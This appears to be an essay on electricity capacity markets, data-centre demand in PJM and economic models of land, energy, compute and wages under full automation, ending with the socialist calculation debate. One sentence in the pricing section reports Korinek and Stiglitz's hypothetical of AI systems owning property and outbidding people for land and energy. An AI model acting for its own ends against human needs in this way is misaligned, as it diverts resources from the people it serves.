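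Part of the reason is physical. PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 MW of projects that it had approved but developers had not built, and cited permits, supply chains and changing costs as reasons. Gas turbine manufacturers have long order books, so a higher price in PJM mostly helps one buyer move ahead of another. The latest auction also took place only about 23 months before the year it covered, because earlier disputes had delayed the schedule. Few developers could start and finish a large plant in that time.

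The price also lasts for only one year. Suppose a plant needs an average of $250 per MW-day for 20 years. If it earns $325 for three years and $29 for the next 17, its average is $73. Investors therefore care less about today's price than about whether high prices will continue, and another cap makes that less likely. Perkins Coie's *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance* says PJM calls this problem a "credibility trap", in which prices are high enough to show that the region needs plants but not dependable enough for lenders.

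A higher price would do little to discourage data centres either. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts. At $325 per MW-day, that much capacity costs 1.9 cents an hour, and at $555 it would cost 3.2 cents. Renting the chip costs about $2.74 an hour, so the increase is less than half a per cent of the rent.

The same increase matters much more to a household. If its supplier passed on the whole cost, a household that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $32 a year for capacity at the 2024/25 price, $356 at a price of $325 per megawatt-day, and $607 at $555 per megawatt-day.

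A high price could still persuade data centres to switch off for short periods. At a capacity price of $325, the charge for one chip is about $166 a year, which the chip earns in 61 hours. An operator who could avoid the charge by switching off during grid shortages would gain if the shortages totalled fewer than 61 hours a year. At $555, the limit would be 103 hours. Some AI work, such as training a model, is easier to pause than answering customers.

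### Waiting for a connection

Power plants and data centres both have to apply to connect to the grid, even if the plant has won the auction or the data centre can pay for the electricity. Engineers then study whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need.

For years PJM studied new plants in the order in which they applied. A place in the queue was cheap and might become valuable, so developers applied for many projects they were unlikely to build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 13 per cent of the capacity that developers applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024. Withdrawals could also raise costs for the remaining projects. If ten projects split the cost of a $100 million upgrade equally, each pays $10 million. If five withdraw, the rest must pay $20 million each. That may cause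 more to withdraw and force engineers to repeat the study.

In 2023 PJM began to study projects in groups and to favour those that were ready to build. Developers now have to show that they control the land and pay an initial deposit of $4,000 per megawatt, or $800,000 for a 200-megawatt project, and they pay more as the project advances. This discourages speculation, but the requirements don't measure how useful a project would be, so a well-funded project in a place that needs little power can pass more easily than a poorer one in a place that needs a lot. PJM also created a faster track for up to ten large projects with a state's backing, which gives officials more say in which projects are chosen.

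Data-centre developers apply to the local utility for a grid connection, and a developer who needs only one site may apply to several utilities. If four utilities each receive a request for the same 300 MW data centre, their forecasts can include 1,200 MW for a building that will use 300 MW. PJM then buys capacity for some of this demand, which raises the auction price.

This error can be very large. After the July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short, PJM asked FERC to let it buy that amount in a special "backstop" purchase. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns over who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*), and PJM postponed it. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies say the purchase might now be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces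 utility risks*). If the new forecasts are right, the July price mostly signalled demand that will not arrive by 2028.

### Bringing a power plant or accepting interruptions

PJM is also working on a scheme called "Connect and Manage", which would let large users connect sooner if they agree to operate flexibly when necessary (PJM, 2026). A more ambitious option would end the rule that everyone receives the same reliability. Customers or states that paid for less new supply could then lose power first in an emergency (E&E News, *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*). This would put a price on reliability, and some AI companies might happily buy less of it. It would be harder to defend if poor households also bought less and lost their heating.

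Ireland has gone further in setting conditions for data centres, which used 22 per cent of its metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 its regulator told grid companies to consider an applicant's location, its ability to generate its own power and its willingness to use less when supply was tight. The national grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres until 2028 around Dublin, where the grid was most crowded. The regulator's December 2025 policy requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand. After a six-year transition, they must also get 80 per cent of their yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland.

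The Irish rules protect other customers from much of the cost and deter speculative applicants. But they impose the same requirement on every data centre, even if some could switch off cheaply and others could pay for a plant elsewhere at lower cost. They may also lead to many small gas plants where one large plant would have cost less.

### Land near the grid in Loudoun County

A grid connection can become very valuable even when the utility does not auction it, and much of that value goes to whoever owns suitable land. In Loudoun County, Virginia, Microsoft paid $465.5 million for 124 acres in Leesburg in 2024, or $3.75 million an acre. In 2025 the investment firm SDC Capital Partners paid $615 million for 97 acres, or $6.3 million an acre. Farmland elsewhere in the county sells for a small fraction of these per-acre prices.

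The value of opening sooner helps explain such prices. Suppose an acre can hold 3 megawatts of data centre, or about 2,100 H100s. Rented at $2.74 an hour each, they would bring in about $51 million a year. If a tenth of that remained after all other costs, opening a year earlier would be worth about $5 million an acre. A buyer may therefore pay millions for a site that can connect sooner, even if its soil is no better than that of ordinary farmland.

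The price of land works as a signal insofar as it encourages developers to build upwards or look in other counties, but it can't produce more land beside an existing substation. Being near a substation doesn't guarantee power either. In 2022 the local utility, Dominion Energy, warned that it could not fully supply new data centres in eastern Loudoun until it had built more power lines.

Local government also limits supply. In March 2025, Loudoun County's elected board ended developers' right to build data centres in parts of the county without its permission, so a new proposal generally needs a public hearing and a vote. Residents had complained about noise, power lines and large buildings close to homes, although taxes on data centres help keep taxes on those homes down. Such limits protect things that the price of land leaves out, such as a quiet street, but they also make sites that already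 have approval more valuable.

Opposition has spread well beyond Virginia. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July 2026 that cancelled projects, new taxes and bans on construction could make lending to data centres riskier.

### Should households have to outbid AI companies?

Power producers argue that governments have prevented prices from working. pv magazine USA's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal* includes a statement from their lobby that blames years of artificially low prices and asks politicians not to intervene further. The argument has considerable merit, because the auction was designed to give investors three years' notice under stable rules, and they have had neither. One analyst told Utility Dive that the region was heading for an "intervention doom loop", in which each measure to hold down prices weakens investment and leads to another measure.

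But prices alone would not have solved the problem quickly, because developers would still have needed permits and waited as long for turbines. FERC commissioner David Rosner, who voted to extend the cap, wrote in the decision that prices "cannot do the job alone". Lahvis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and add that under the current rules even high and lasting prices would not secure enough power at the lowest cost.

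The opposing argument is that households should not have to compete with AI companies for something they need. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, partly because of the auction. A family that turns off its air conditioning to save money frees power for a few chips whose owner would hardly notice the price. This result is efficient by the auction's standard because the owner is willing to pay more, but much of that difference exists because the owner has more money. In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, PJM's chief economist, Graf (2026), acknowledges that economically rational price swings are straining the agreement between states on which the market depends.

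The case for a price cap is strongest when nobody can build new plants in time to respond to a higher price, since the increase then mainly transfers money from customers to plant owners. Each extension of the cap weakens the case, because someone deciding in 2026 whether to build a plant that will open in 2031 has to consider what the cap will be by then.

The market monitor proposes to separate new data centres from other customers. Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), new data centres would sign 15-year contracts with new power plants or buy from them in an auction of their own. Those that did neither would have to accept interruptions. If there were too few plants, prices would still allocate the power, which would go to the data centres that bid most, but households would not be bidding against them. A developer who cancelled a project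 would bear the loss. The 15-year contracts would also give lenders certainty that a one-year price does not.

This would probably protect households much better than the cap does, but it also has drawbacks. Only new plants could sell in the data-centre auction, which would exclude expansions of existing plants and payments to customers who use less, though these are often the quickest sources of capacity. If capacity cost households $100 per megawatt-day and data centres $600, a household that could easily use less at the peak would save only $100 for each megawatt-day it freed, even though a data centre would pay $600 for it.

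Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the costs of their data centres. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that they could not keep this promise in PJM without a separate auction. In late November, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to order one and to postpone the next regular auction, planned for 9 December, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM replied that the change was too large to settle in less than two weeks, and that removing data centres from the auction could leave the region with less power. PJM is introducing stricter checks on large customers' forecasts, but it usually finishes its new forecast in February, two months after the planned auction.

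## Models of a fully automated economy: the price of land, energy and compute

Households in the PJM region pay more for electricity partly because AI companies want the same power. If machines did nearly all work, people and companies could compete similarly for every input that stayed limited. Economists who have modelled such an economy disagree about whether land and compute would become more expensive, and about what would happen to wages. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how much people want and what machines need.

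### Why cheap goods can raise the price of land

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models what happens to land when other goods become cheap to make. In the model, people want land, automated goods and a general resource that they can either consume directly or turn into automated goods. Energy is a reasonable example of the resource, since it can heat a home or run a factory. The amounts of land and of the resource are fixed. The model leaves out wages, so people's purchasing power comes entirely from what they own.

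The economy has *M* units of the resource, and all prices are in units of it. There are *S* units of land, and using one of them costs *p*. Machines make *X* automated goods, using *q* units of the resource for each. Competition keeps the price of each good at *q*, so people spend *qX* on automated goods and have *M* − *qX* left to consume directly.

A person who uses *s* units of land and directly consumes *z* units of the resource gets satisfaction of β log *s* + γ log *z* from them, where β and γ measure how strongly people want each one. One more unit of land adds β/*s* and costs *p*, while one more unit of the resource adds γ/*z* and costs 1. People get the most for their money when both add the same amount per unit spent, which means that *ps* = (β/γ)*z*. Adding this up over everyone gives

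*pS* = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*)

The left-hand side is the total rent on land. When the amount of land is fixed, total rent rises only if people spend less on automated goods.

Suppose that people want land and the resource equally, so that β = γ, and that there are 1,000 units of the resource and 100 of land. At first, automated goods cost 1 unit of the resource each, and people buy 600. That leaves 400 units of the resource, so the price of land is 4. Then the cost of an automated good falls to 0.1.

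| | Automated goods bought | Spending on them | Resource left over | Price of land | Automated goods that one unit of land costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 600 | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Use doubles | 1,200 | 120 | 880 | 8.8 | 88 |
| Use rises tenfold | 6,000 | 600 | 400 | 4 | 40 |
| Use rises fifteenfold | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

Automated goods are equally cheap in the last three rows, yet land can cost more than before, the same or much less. The price of land rises or falls depending on whether the elasticity of demand is below or above one, the same threshold as in the Jevons paradox. Even if people spent nothing on automated goods, the price of land could only reach 10.

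The last column shows why people might still feel that land had become expensive. Land becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods in every case, even the one in which its price falls from 4 to 1. Energy does too, since one unit now buys ten automated goods instead of one.

Higher rents also make landowners richer, and they might use the money to bid rents up further. Song proves that rents cannot keep rising this way. Owners spend only part of any extra income on land (at most half if β = γ), so a higher price always reduces demand for land. Exactly one price makes demand equal supply, and the market moves towards it from any starting point.

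### How soon people have enough

Whether use doubles or rises fifteenfold depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more. Song measures this by the curvature ρ = −*xv*″(*x*)/*v*′(*x*), where *v*(*x*) is the satisfaction a person gets from *x* automated goods. ρ is the percentage by which the value of one more good drops when a person's consumption rises by one per cent. If ρ is 2, someone who has twice as many goods values the next one a quarter as much, and spends less on such goods as they get cheaper. If ρ is a half, doubling the number of goods lowers the value of the next one by only 29 per cent, and spending rises as they get cheaper. When everyone has the same wealth and tastes, the rent on land therefore rises with automation if ρ is above 1, stays constant if ρ is 1 and falls if ρ is below 1.

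In a simulation where machines become 100,000 times as productive, the price of land rises from about 2.8 to 9.9 when ρ is 1.8. It stays at 3.3 when ρ is 1 and falls from 3.8 to almost zero when ρ is 0.6. These numbers illustrate the theory and are not forecasts, because nobody has measured ρ for automated goods as a whole.

History gives some support to a high value. In the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas points out that farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became much cheaper, but people can only eat so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on it. But automated goods would include many things that nobody has invented yet, and people tire of any one product much sooner than of new products in general. Weak evidence from American businesses' spending on AI tokens fits a value close to 1.

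### When machines need land too

In Dupuit's hilltop town, the price of energy rose because households bought so much more water, which takes energy to pump. Heavy buying of automated goods makes land cheaper in the table above because, in this model, no land is needed to make them.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied an economy in which production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land. They assume that a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human one. Suppose that 100 people work on 100 units of land, and that output equals the square root of the product of land and labour. Workers and landowners then each receive half of the output. Firms add machine workers until one more would add only as much output as it costs to run.

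| Cost of a machine worker | Human and machine workers | Output | Total human wages | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to use | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 200 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |

The rest of the output pays for the machines. Output rises tenfold from the first row to the last, but wages fall by nine-tenths because a person can earn no more than the machine that would do the same job. Landowners gain because each unit of land has more workers on it. Korinek and Stiglitz show that when firms add one machine worker, existing workers' loss of income exactly equals the gain for the owners of whatever the workers use.

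Human wages need not fall in absolute terms if firms can make more of everything else that workers need to do their jobs, though they would become a tiny share of income. If the 100 units were buildings and equipment instead of land, firms could build more of them as they added machines, and each worker would be as productive as before. Korinek and Stiglitz also note that a fixed supply of housing land could make workers worse off even then, because they would have to outbid richer people to live near a city centre.

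The two views of land can be combined by supposing that the makers of automated goods in Song's model also spend a constant share of their revenue on land. More spending on automated goods would then raise the total rent if this share exceeded β/(β + γ), the fraction of people's remaining spending that goes to land after they buy automated goods. In the example with β = γ, the threshold is a half, which few industries would reach. If people spent only a tenth of the remainder on land, the threshold would be a tenth, which an automated farm might well exceed. So cheap software and cheap food could push the price of land in opposite directions even if demand for both grew equally fast.

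Energy is harder to classify than land because its supply is limited in any one year but can grow as people build more solar farms. Machines might make the panels very cheaply, in which case the long-run price of energy would depend mostly on land, grid connections and storage. A model that treats energy supply as fixed is therefore more useful for the first few years of rapid automation than for later decades.

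### Wages tied to the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. A worker is then worth the compute an employer would otherwise need to do the same work.

Suppose 3 chips can do an accountant's work, and each chip could produce 10 a day doing something else. Hiring the accountant frees 3 chips, so competing employers will pay 30 a day. If there are 100 such workers and 700 chips, the workers are equivalent to 300 chips and receive 30 per cent of all income. If the number of chips grows to 29,700, each worker still earns 30 a day, but together they receive only 1 per cent. As the number of chips keeps growing, the workers' share approaches zero and almost all income goes to the owners of compute.

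In Restrepo's model, the price of compute stays above zero even when compute becomes extremely plentiful. The model distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can keep growing only if it does more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does every kind of it, alone or alongside people. After that, doubling both compute and labour doubles output, and each extra chip adds about the same amount of output. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to justify using chips for it.

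Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they do now and earn their old wages, so competition would prevent the loss. But the argument depends on compute and labour being the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. If the zone needs farmland or electricity, it must pay the same price as the AI companies do, and its members may end up poorer than today.

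Restrepo answers that AI could help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents taken together would still rise. In the table of machine workers, their total rises from 100 in the first row to 125 in the second and 505 in the third. If each of the 100 people owned one unit of land, a person's income would rise from 1 to 1.25 and then to 5.05. Restrepo's claim is therefore true of people as a group, but the income of someone who had only wages would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.05.

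Both sets of results would change if machines could never do some essential job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that machines often struggle with physical tasks that people find easy. In its model, output depends on both mental and physical work, and physical work always receives a constant share of income. If AI takes over all mental work but an essential physical task still needs people, workers keep that share however much compute there is. With a share of a fifth, wages would grow as fast as the economy. Workers would lose this protection as soon as robots could do the task at any affordable cost.

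Until then, specialists may lose more than other workers. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out in *Organizing Intelligence* that skilled people earn a scarcity rent because nobody can copy them, whereas a company can copy an AI model's skills for the cost of compute. In one of their examples without AI, there are only six coders, and each earns about six times what they could get elsewhere. But teams can be harder to replace than individuals. When six writers join the coders, everyone's weaknesses matter less and a coder's pay nearly triples. Such a team can outperform an AI that is better than its average member, so comparing one person with one model may understate what human workers could still earn.

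### Can compute become free?

The supply of compute can grow, unlike that of land, because companies can make more chips and get more out of each one. How its price changes depends on whether people run out of uses for it.

Song first considers a fixed stock of chips that work together with other resources. Output is *X* = *AK*^η *Z*^(1−η), where *K* is the number of chips, *Z* is the amount of other resources, *A* is productivity, and η is the share of revenue that goes to the chips' owners. Suppose that η is a half, that there are 10 chips, and that people want exactly 100 units of output. If *A* is 2, production needs 250 units of other resources, and the chips' owners also receive 250. If *A* rises to 20, production needs only 2.5 units, and the owners receive 2.5. All 10 chips are still running, but their owners have lost 99 per cent of their income because people already have all the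 output they want.

The result is very different if output itself is limited and people want more than the limit allows. Suppose that 100 people each own 10 units of resources and an equal share in a network that can provide only one unit of an AI service per person. Each person would pay half of what they have left for direct consumption for that unit. If the service takes 2 units of resources to provide, each person has 8 left and is willing to pay 4, so the network's owners collect a scarcity rent of 2 per person. If better technology cuts the resources needed to 0.2 units, each person has 9.8 left and is willing to pay 4.9, and the rent rises to 4.7. The service now takes 90 per cent fewer resources to provide, but its price has risen and the owners receive the whole saving.

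In Song's simulations, total compute rent drops from about 64 to almost zero when the stock of chips is fixed, and rises from about 446 to 607 when there is a lasting limit on output. A physical shortage of chips therefore doesn't guarantee their owners a lasting income. Their income lasts only if output is held back by a limit that better chips and software cannot relieve, such as a legal cap on AI use. Ordinary AI services seem unlikely to face such a limit, because each improvement lets the same chips and power lines serve more people.

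Luis Garicano reaches a similar conclusion in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) by comparing the supply of compute with the supply of problems. In his model, a solved problem is worth 1 and an AI working alone solves a given share of the problems it tries, say 0.8. If there are more problems than the available compute can attempt, compute earns 0.8 per attempt and the right to work on a problem is worth nothing. If there is more compute than problems, some compute sits idle, so its price falls to zero and whoever controls access to the problems earns the 0.8.

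Creating new tasks also costs money, because somebody has to turn a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt, supply the data, check the result and take responsibility for it. If this costs 0.3 per task, entrepreneurs will create tasks until they have used up the spare compute, and its price will settle at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If it costs 0.9, nobody will create new tasks and the spare compute will remain worthless.

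The effect on workers depends on whether AI needs a person involved. If there is a glut of compute and AI can work alone, people less capable than the AI lose their jobs. If the law or the nature of the job requires a person for every task, human time becomes scarce and all the income goes to workers. Garicano gives the example of radiologists. AI systems could beat them on some tests by 2017, but hospitals still need someone to handle unusual cases and bear the liability. Demand for radiologists is at a record high.

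The main weakness of Garicano's optimistic case is that it assumes every solved problem is worth 1, no matter how many the AI has already solved. Entrepreneurs would presumably start with the most valuable ones. If the thousandth task of some kind is worth only 0.2, it will not cover a cost of 0.3, so a surplus of compute could appear even though creating tasks is cheap. Restrepo's steady price for compute has the same weakness. The fall in compute rent in Song's model depends on people eventually having enough, a possibility that both Garicano and Restrepo leave out.

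### The demand for human contact

Imas argues that people will still have plenty to spend money on even if they tire of automated goods, because they increasingly want things whose value depends on a person having provided them. These include teaching, nursing, therapy, live performance and handmade objects. Starbucks, for example, automated much of its coffee-making, then decided that this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas per shop.

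Some of the evidence comes from how spending changes with income. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changes in relative prices, explain more than three-quarters of the shift from farming to manufacturing and services.

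The rest comes from experiments on exclusivity. In one, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some randomly chosen people could not have it. In another, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. These results support the idea that machine-made things feel easy to replace. They are less informative about nurses and teachers, whom people seldom value for being exclusive.

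The economist Philip Trammell objects that the rich have spent more on human performers than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people now spend almost nothing on them despite being hundreds of times richer. This is largely because inventors keep giving people new things to buy. Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example, and care, education and hospitality already make up a large part of the economy. This answers the point about performers, but it does not show that AI will fail to provide attractive substitutes for teachers or therapists.

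If Imas is right, human time would behave much like land in Song's model, except that everybody owns some. If people wanted each other's attention as strongly as they wanted land in the first table, total pay for attention would equal total land rent in every row, and would rise from 400 to 880 when the use of automated goods doubled. But this assumes that rich people's spending on attention rises in proportion to their wealth. One person has little use for a thousand teachers, so pay could be much lower if a few people owned nearly everything. Imas accepts that land, energy and compute may absorb a lot of income, and that workers' share may shrink.

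### How ownership affects access

In the first table, the price of land says nothing about who uses it. Song shows that, once people's use of automated goods is settled, a person's share of land use is

*u* = (1 − δ)μ + δε

Here ε is the share of all land that the person owns, and μ is the person's share of all purchasing power left after spending on automated goods, not counting land rents. The weight δ equals β/(β + γ), which is one half if people want land and the resource equally. The formula holds because everyone spends the share δ of their remaining purchasing power, including land rents, on land.

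Suppose that 100 people each have 10 units of the resource and spend 6 of them on automated goods. Fifty people own two units of land each, and the other fifty own none. At a price of 4 per unit of land, an owner has the remaining 4 units of the resource plus 8 in rent, spends half of that total on land and uses 1.5 units of land. A tenant has only the remaining 4, also spends half on land and uses half a unit.

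If the cost of automated goods now falls tenfold and their use doubles, the price of land rises to 8.8. An owner then has 8.8 plus 17.6 in rent and still uses 1.5 units of land, while a tenant has 8.8 and still uses half a unit. Automation has made both better off. The tenant has twice as many automated goods as before and more than twice as much of the resource to consume directly, but no more land.

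Ownership of compute can matter in the same way, but only if compute earns a lasting rent. In Song's simulation with a limit on output, owning a tenth of all compute would raise a person's share of all land use by about 3 percentage points. In the simulation with a fixed stock of chips, the same person would eventually gain nothing.

The formula also implies that redistributing one kind of property can make access less equal. Suppose that Ana has 70 per cent of the purchasing power and 30 per cent of the land, and Ben has the reverse. Each uses half the land. If a reform divides ownership of the land equally between them, Ana will use 60 per cent of it and Ben 40. But rich people usually own more property as well. If Ana had started with 70 per cent of both, the reform would have cut her share of land use from 70 per cent to 60.

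Giving money to poorer people does not necessarily lower rents either. If a rich person would spend 10 of an extra 100 on land and a poor person would spend 30, moving 100 from the rich person to the poor person adds 20 to the demand for land. The poor person can then afford more land, but everyone else pays a little more for it.

These calculations leave out saving, which could widen the gaps over time. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) note that capital accumulation is naturally limited today, because capital such as hammers loses value when there are too few workers to use it. Full automation would remove this limit. They expect inequality to keep growing, with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in AI owning more and more.

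### Do prices still work, and for whom?

In all these models, prices still carry information once machines do most of the work. They allocate scarce inputs to the buyers who will pay most for them. Where compute becomes free, its zero price is accurate because another chip would add nothing.

This supports prices less than it may seem to, because the models assume away two of the three failures that the toll bridge illustrated. In Song's model, automated goods have no fixed cost, so there is no shortfall to cover, and they are rival, unlike software or a design. Competition keeps every price at cost, whereas a monopoly could keep charging 1 for something that costs 0.1. The model also has only one good in fixed supply. If buyers needed land and grid connections together, as data centres do, there might not be a single price for each at which supply meets demand.

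The models are most informative about purchasing power. In the example of owners and tenants, everyone wants land equally strongly, but owners already use three times as much, so an extra unit would add three times as much to a tenant's satisfaction as to an owner's. Yet both would pay 8.8 for it, so the two uses count equally in the market. Korinek and Stiglitz describe an extreme case. If AI systems could own property and act for themselves, they might outbid people for land and energy, and prices in a properly functioning market would then direct both away from human needs.

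The state can change who benefits from land without giving up its price. Suppose it took half of all land rent in the example and divided it equally among the 100 people, giving each 4.4. Owners would then use 1.25 units of land and tenants 0.75, but the price would still be 8.8, so anyone deciding whether to use more land would face the same cost as before. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the general point, familiar from Hotelling's case for taxing land, that taxing rents does not reduce efficiency. This is simpler to apply to land than to compute, because part of the income from compute is the normal return investors require before they will build more chips, and taxing that part would leave fewer chips.

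## Planning without market prices: from Mises to Chile's Cybersyn

In the models of full automation, owners can sell land, energy and compute to the highest bidder. If a state owned all three and nobody traded them, officials would have to decide who got them. In the socialist calculation debate, which began around 1920, economists argued over whether officials could do this sensibly without market prices. They were thinking of steelworks and railways, but most of their arguments apply just as well when machines do the work.

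### Neurath and Mises

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath had studied how governments ran their economies in wartime. Armies needed certain numbers of shells and boots, and officials assigned steel and leather to make them with little regard to profit. In 1919 Neurath argued that peacetime governments should also plan in physical quantities. Statisticians would draw up several complete plans, each listing the food, housing, coal and hours of work it involved, and people would choose between the plans as wholes. Neurath thought no single unit of measurement could settle this choice. Whether to use up a coal seam or make people work harder depends partly on a judgement about whether later generations will get enough power from rivers and the sun.

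His fellow Austrian Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Mises accepted that people under socialism would know which consumer goods they wanted and could swap rations. But he argued that goods used to make other goods would have no prices, because the state would own every mine and machine and nobody would buy or sell them.

Suppose a new railway would take 500 tonnes of steel to build and save 300 tonnes of coal a year. Officials cannot subtract steel from coal, so they need a common unit, which in a market economy is money. Mises thought the state could not create real prices by having its coal office charge its iron office, because neither would own what it traded.

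Many socialists wanted to count hours of labour instead of using market prices. Mises gave the example of two goods that each take 10 hours of labour in all. One needs two units of a scarce raw material and the other needs one. Counting hours gives the two goods the same value and ignores the extra material.

Mises conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could keep using the methods it had inherited from the market. He also conceded that officials might value an input by working out which wants would go unsatisfied without it, which is very close to the definition of a shadow price. But he thought they could not express the result in money.

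### A planning problem with no labour in it

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a way to calculate such values, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. The method, now called linear programming, finds the most valuable combination of products when each product uses inputs in fixed proportions.

Suppose machines do all the work, and a planning office has 90 units of compute and 90 units of power to divide between two goods.

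| | Compute per unit | Power per unit | Worth per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Good B | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If the office makes only good A, the compute runs out after 45 units, which are worth 180 in total. If it makes only good B, the power runs out after 45 units, which are worth 225. The best plan is to make 30 of each, which uses all the compute and power and is worth 30 × 4 + 30 × 5 = 270.

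With 3 more units of power, the office would make 29 of A and 32 of B, worth 276. Each extra unit of power therefore adds 2, which is the shadow price of power. With 3 more units of compute instead, it would make 32 of A and 29 of B, worth 273, so the shadow price of compute is 1.

At these values, the inputs for one unit of A are worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the inputs for one unit of B are worth 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so each good is worth as much as its inputs. No plan can beat 270, because any plan is worth as much as the inputs it uses, and all the inputs together are worth 90 × 1 + 90 × 2 = 270.

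Nobody in this economy buys or sells compute or power, yet both have scarcity values in a common unit. An engineer could use those values to judge a new product without solving the whole problem again. A product that needs one unit of each uses inputs worth 3, so the office should make it only if it is worth more than that. Mises was therefore wrong to think that inputs could have such values only if people owned and exchanged them.

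But the office had to know what A and B were worth before it could start, because different values could change the plan and the shadow prices even with the same machines and power stations. If A were worth 5 and B 4, the best plan would still make 30 of each, but the shadow prices would be 2 for compute and 1 for power. If A were worth 12 and B 5, the office would make 45 of A and no B, leaving half the power idle with a shadow price of zero.

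Consumers could determine the worth of each good by what they pay, which depends on their purchasing power. Planners or voters could also decide it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that Kantorovich avoided the question by assuming that planners had already fixed the proportions of the goods. Somebody still has to choose those proportions. If planners require two of A for every B, the best plan makes 36 of A and 18 of B and leaves 18 units of power unused.

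### Barone's ministry and Lange's board

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had described in a 1908 article how a socialist "Ministry of Production" might find such values. Hayek reprinted the article in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935). The ministry would announce a rate of exchange for every product and input and see what people chose at those rates. It would keep adjusting the rates as long as the gains to some people outweighed the losses to others. Barone showed that this would lead to the same conditions as perfect competition, with every good priced at its cost and every producer using the cheapest method.

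Barone also insisted that the state charge for the resources it owned, because people would waste them if they were free. The state could then distribute the proceeds to everyone as extra income. In the example, the producers of A and B would pay 270 for compute and power. The public would receive the 270, and the producers would still have a reason to use both inputs sparingly.

He doubted that any ministry could work all this out on paper. If production methods never changed, officials could in principle find out what everyone wanted and solve the equations, though the work would be gigantic. But they could find the best methods only by large-scale experiment, and some of the experiments would fail. He therefore thought that socialists who hoped to avoid the waste of failed firms had overlooked the role of such failures in finding the best methods.

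The Polish economist Oskar Lange turned the idea into a practical scheme in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). Consumer goods and labour would have real markets, but a planning board would set the prices of machines, materials and other inputs. State managers would have to take those prices as given, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and produce up to the point where marginal cost equalled price. The board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up.

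Suppose the board in the example starts by charging 2 for compute and 1 for power. Good A then costs 5 to make and is worth only 4, while good B costs 4 and is worth 5. Managers all switch to B, which uses up the power and leaves half the compute idle. The board raises the price of power and lowers the price of compute until power costs 2 and compute costs 1. Both goods then just cover their costs, but they do so at any quantity, so the board still has to watch its stocks to arrive at 30 of each.

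Lange's rule for managers is the same one Hotelling proposed two years later for bridges and railways, so here too the state would have to pay the fixed costs.

### What planners can know

Hayek doubted that any planning board could set prices quickly enough. In his own chapter of *Collectivist Economic Planning*, he argued that two otherwise identical articles are different goods if they differ in location, packaging or age. An advanced economy would therefore have at least hundreds of thousands of goods, and solving that many equations would take more than a lifetime with the methods of the day. Trial and error would be no easier, because almost every change in one price would require changes in hundreds of others.

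A faster computer can weaken that objection, but not Hayek's other one. In the 1945 essay that contains the tin example, he argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Statisticians have to combine things that differ in location and quality, so their totals omit details that matter for particular decisions. Some knowledge does not exist until somebody needs it. An engineer may have no list of solutions to send to the planning office, only what Hayek called "a technique of thought" in his earlier chapter, for finding a solution when conditions change.

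The planning problem helps to separate these objections, which people often confuse. The computation objection concerns how to arrive at 30 of each good. The knowledge objection concerns how to discover that good A needs 2 units of compute, or that it would need only 1.5 in a cooler building. The incentive objection concerns whether the manager who discovers this has any reason to report it.

Suppose the manager of A's factory, to be sure of having enough compute, reports that each unit of A needs 3 units of it. The office will then plan for 18 of A and 36 of B, worth 252 instead of 270. The factory will receive 54 units of compute, use 36 and leave 18 idle. The office calculated correctly from the figures it received, so a faster computer would produce the same bad plan. If the manager had to pay for compute and could keep part of any profit, exaggerating would lose the manager money.

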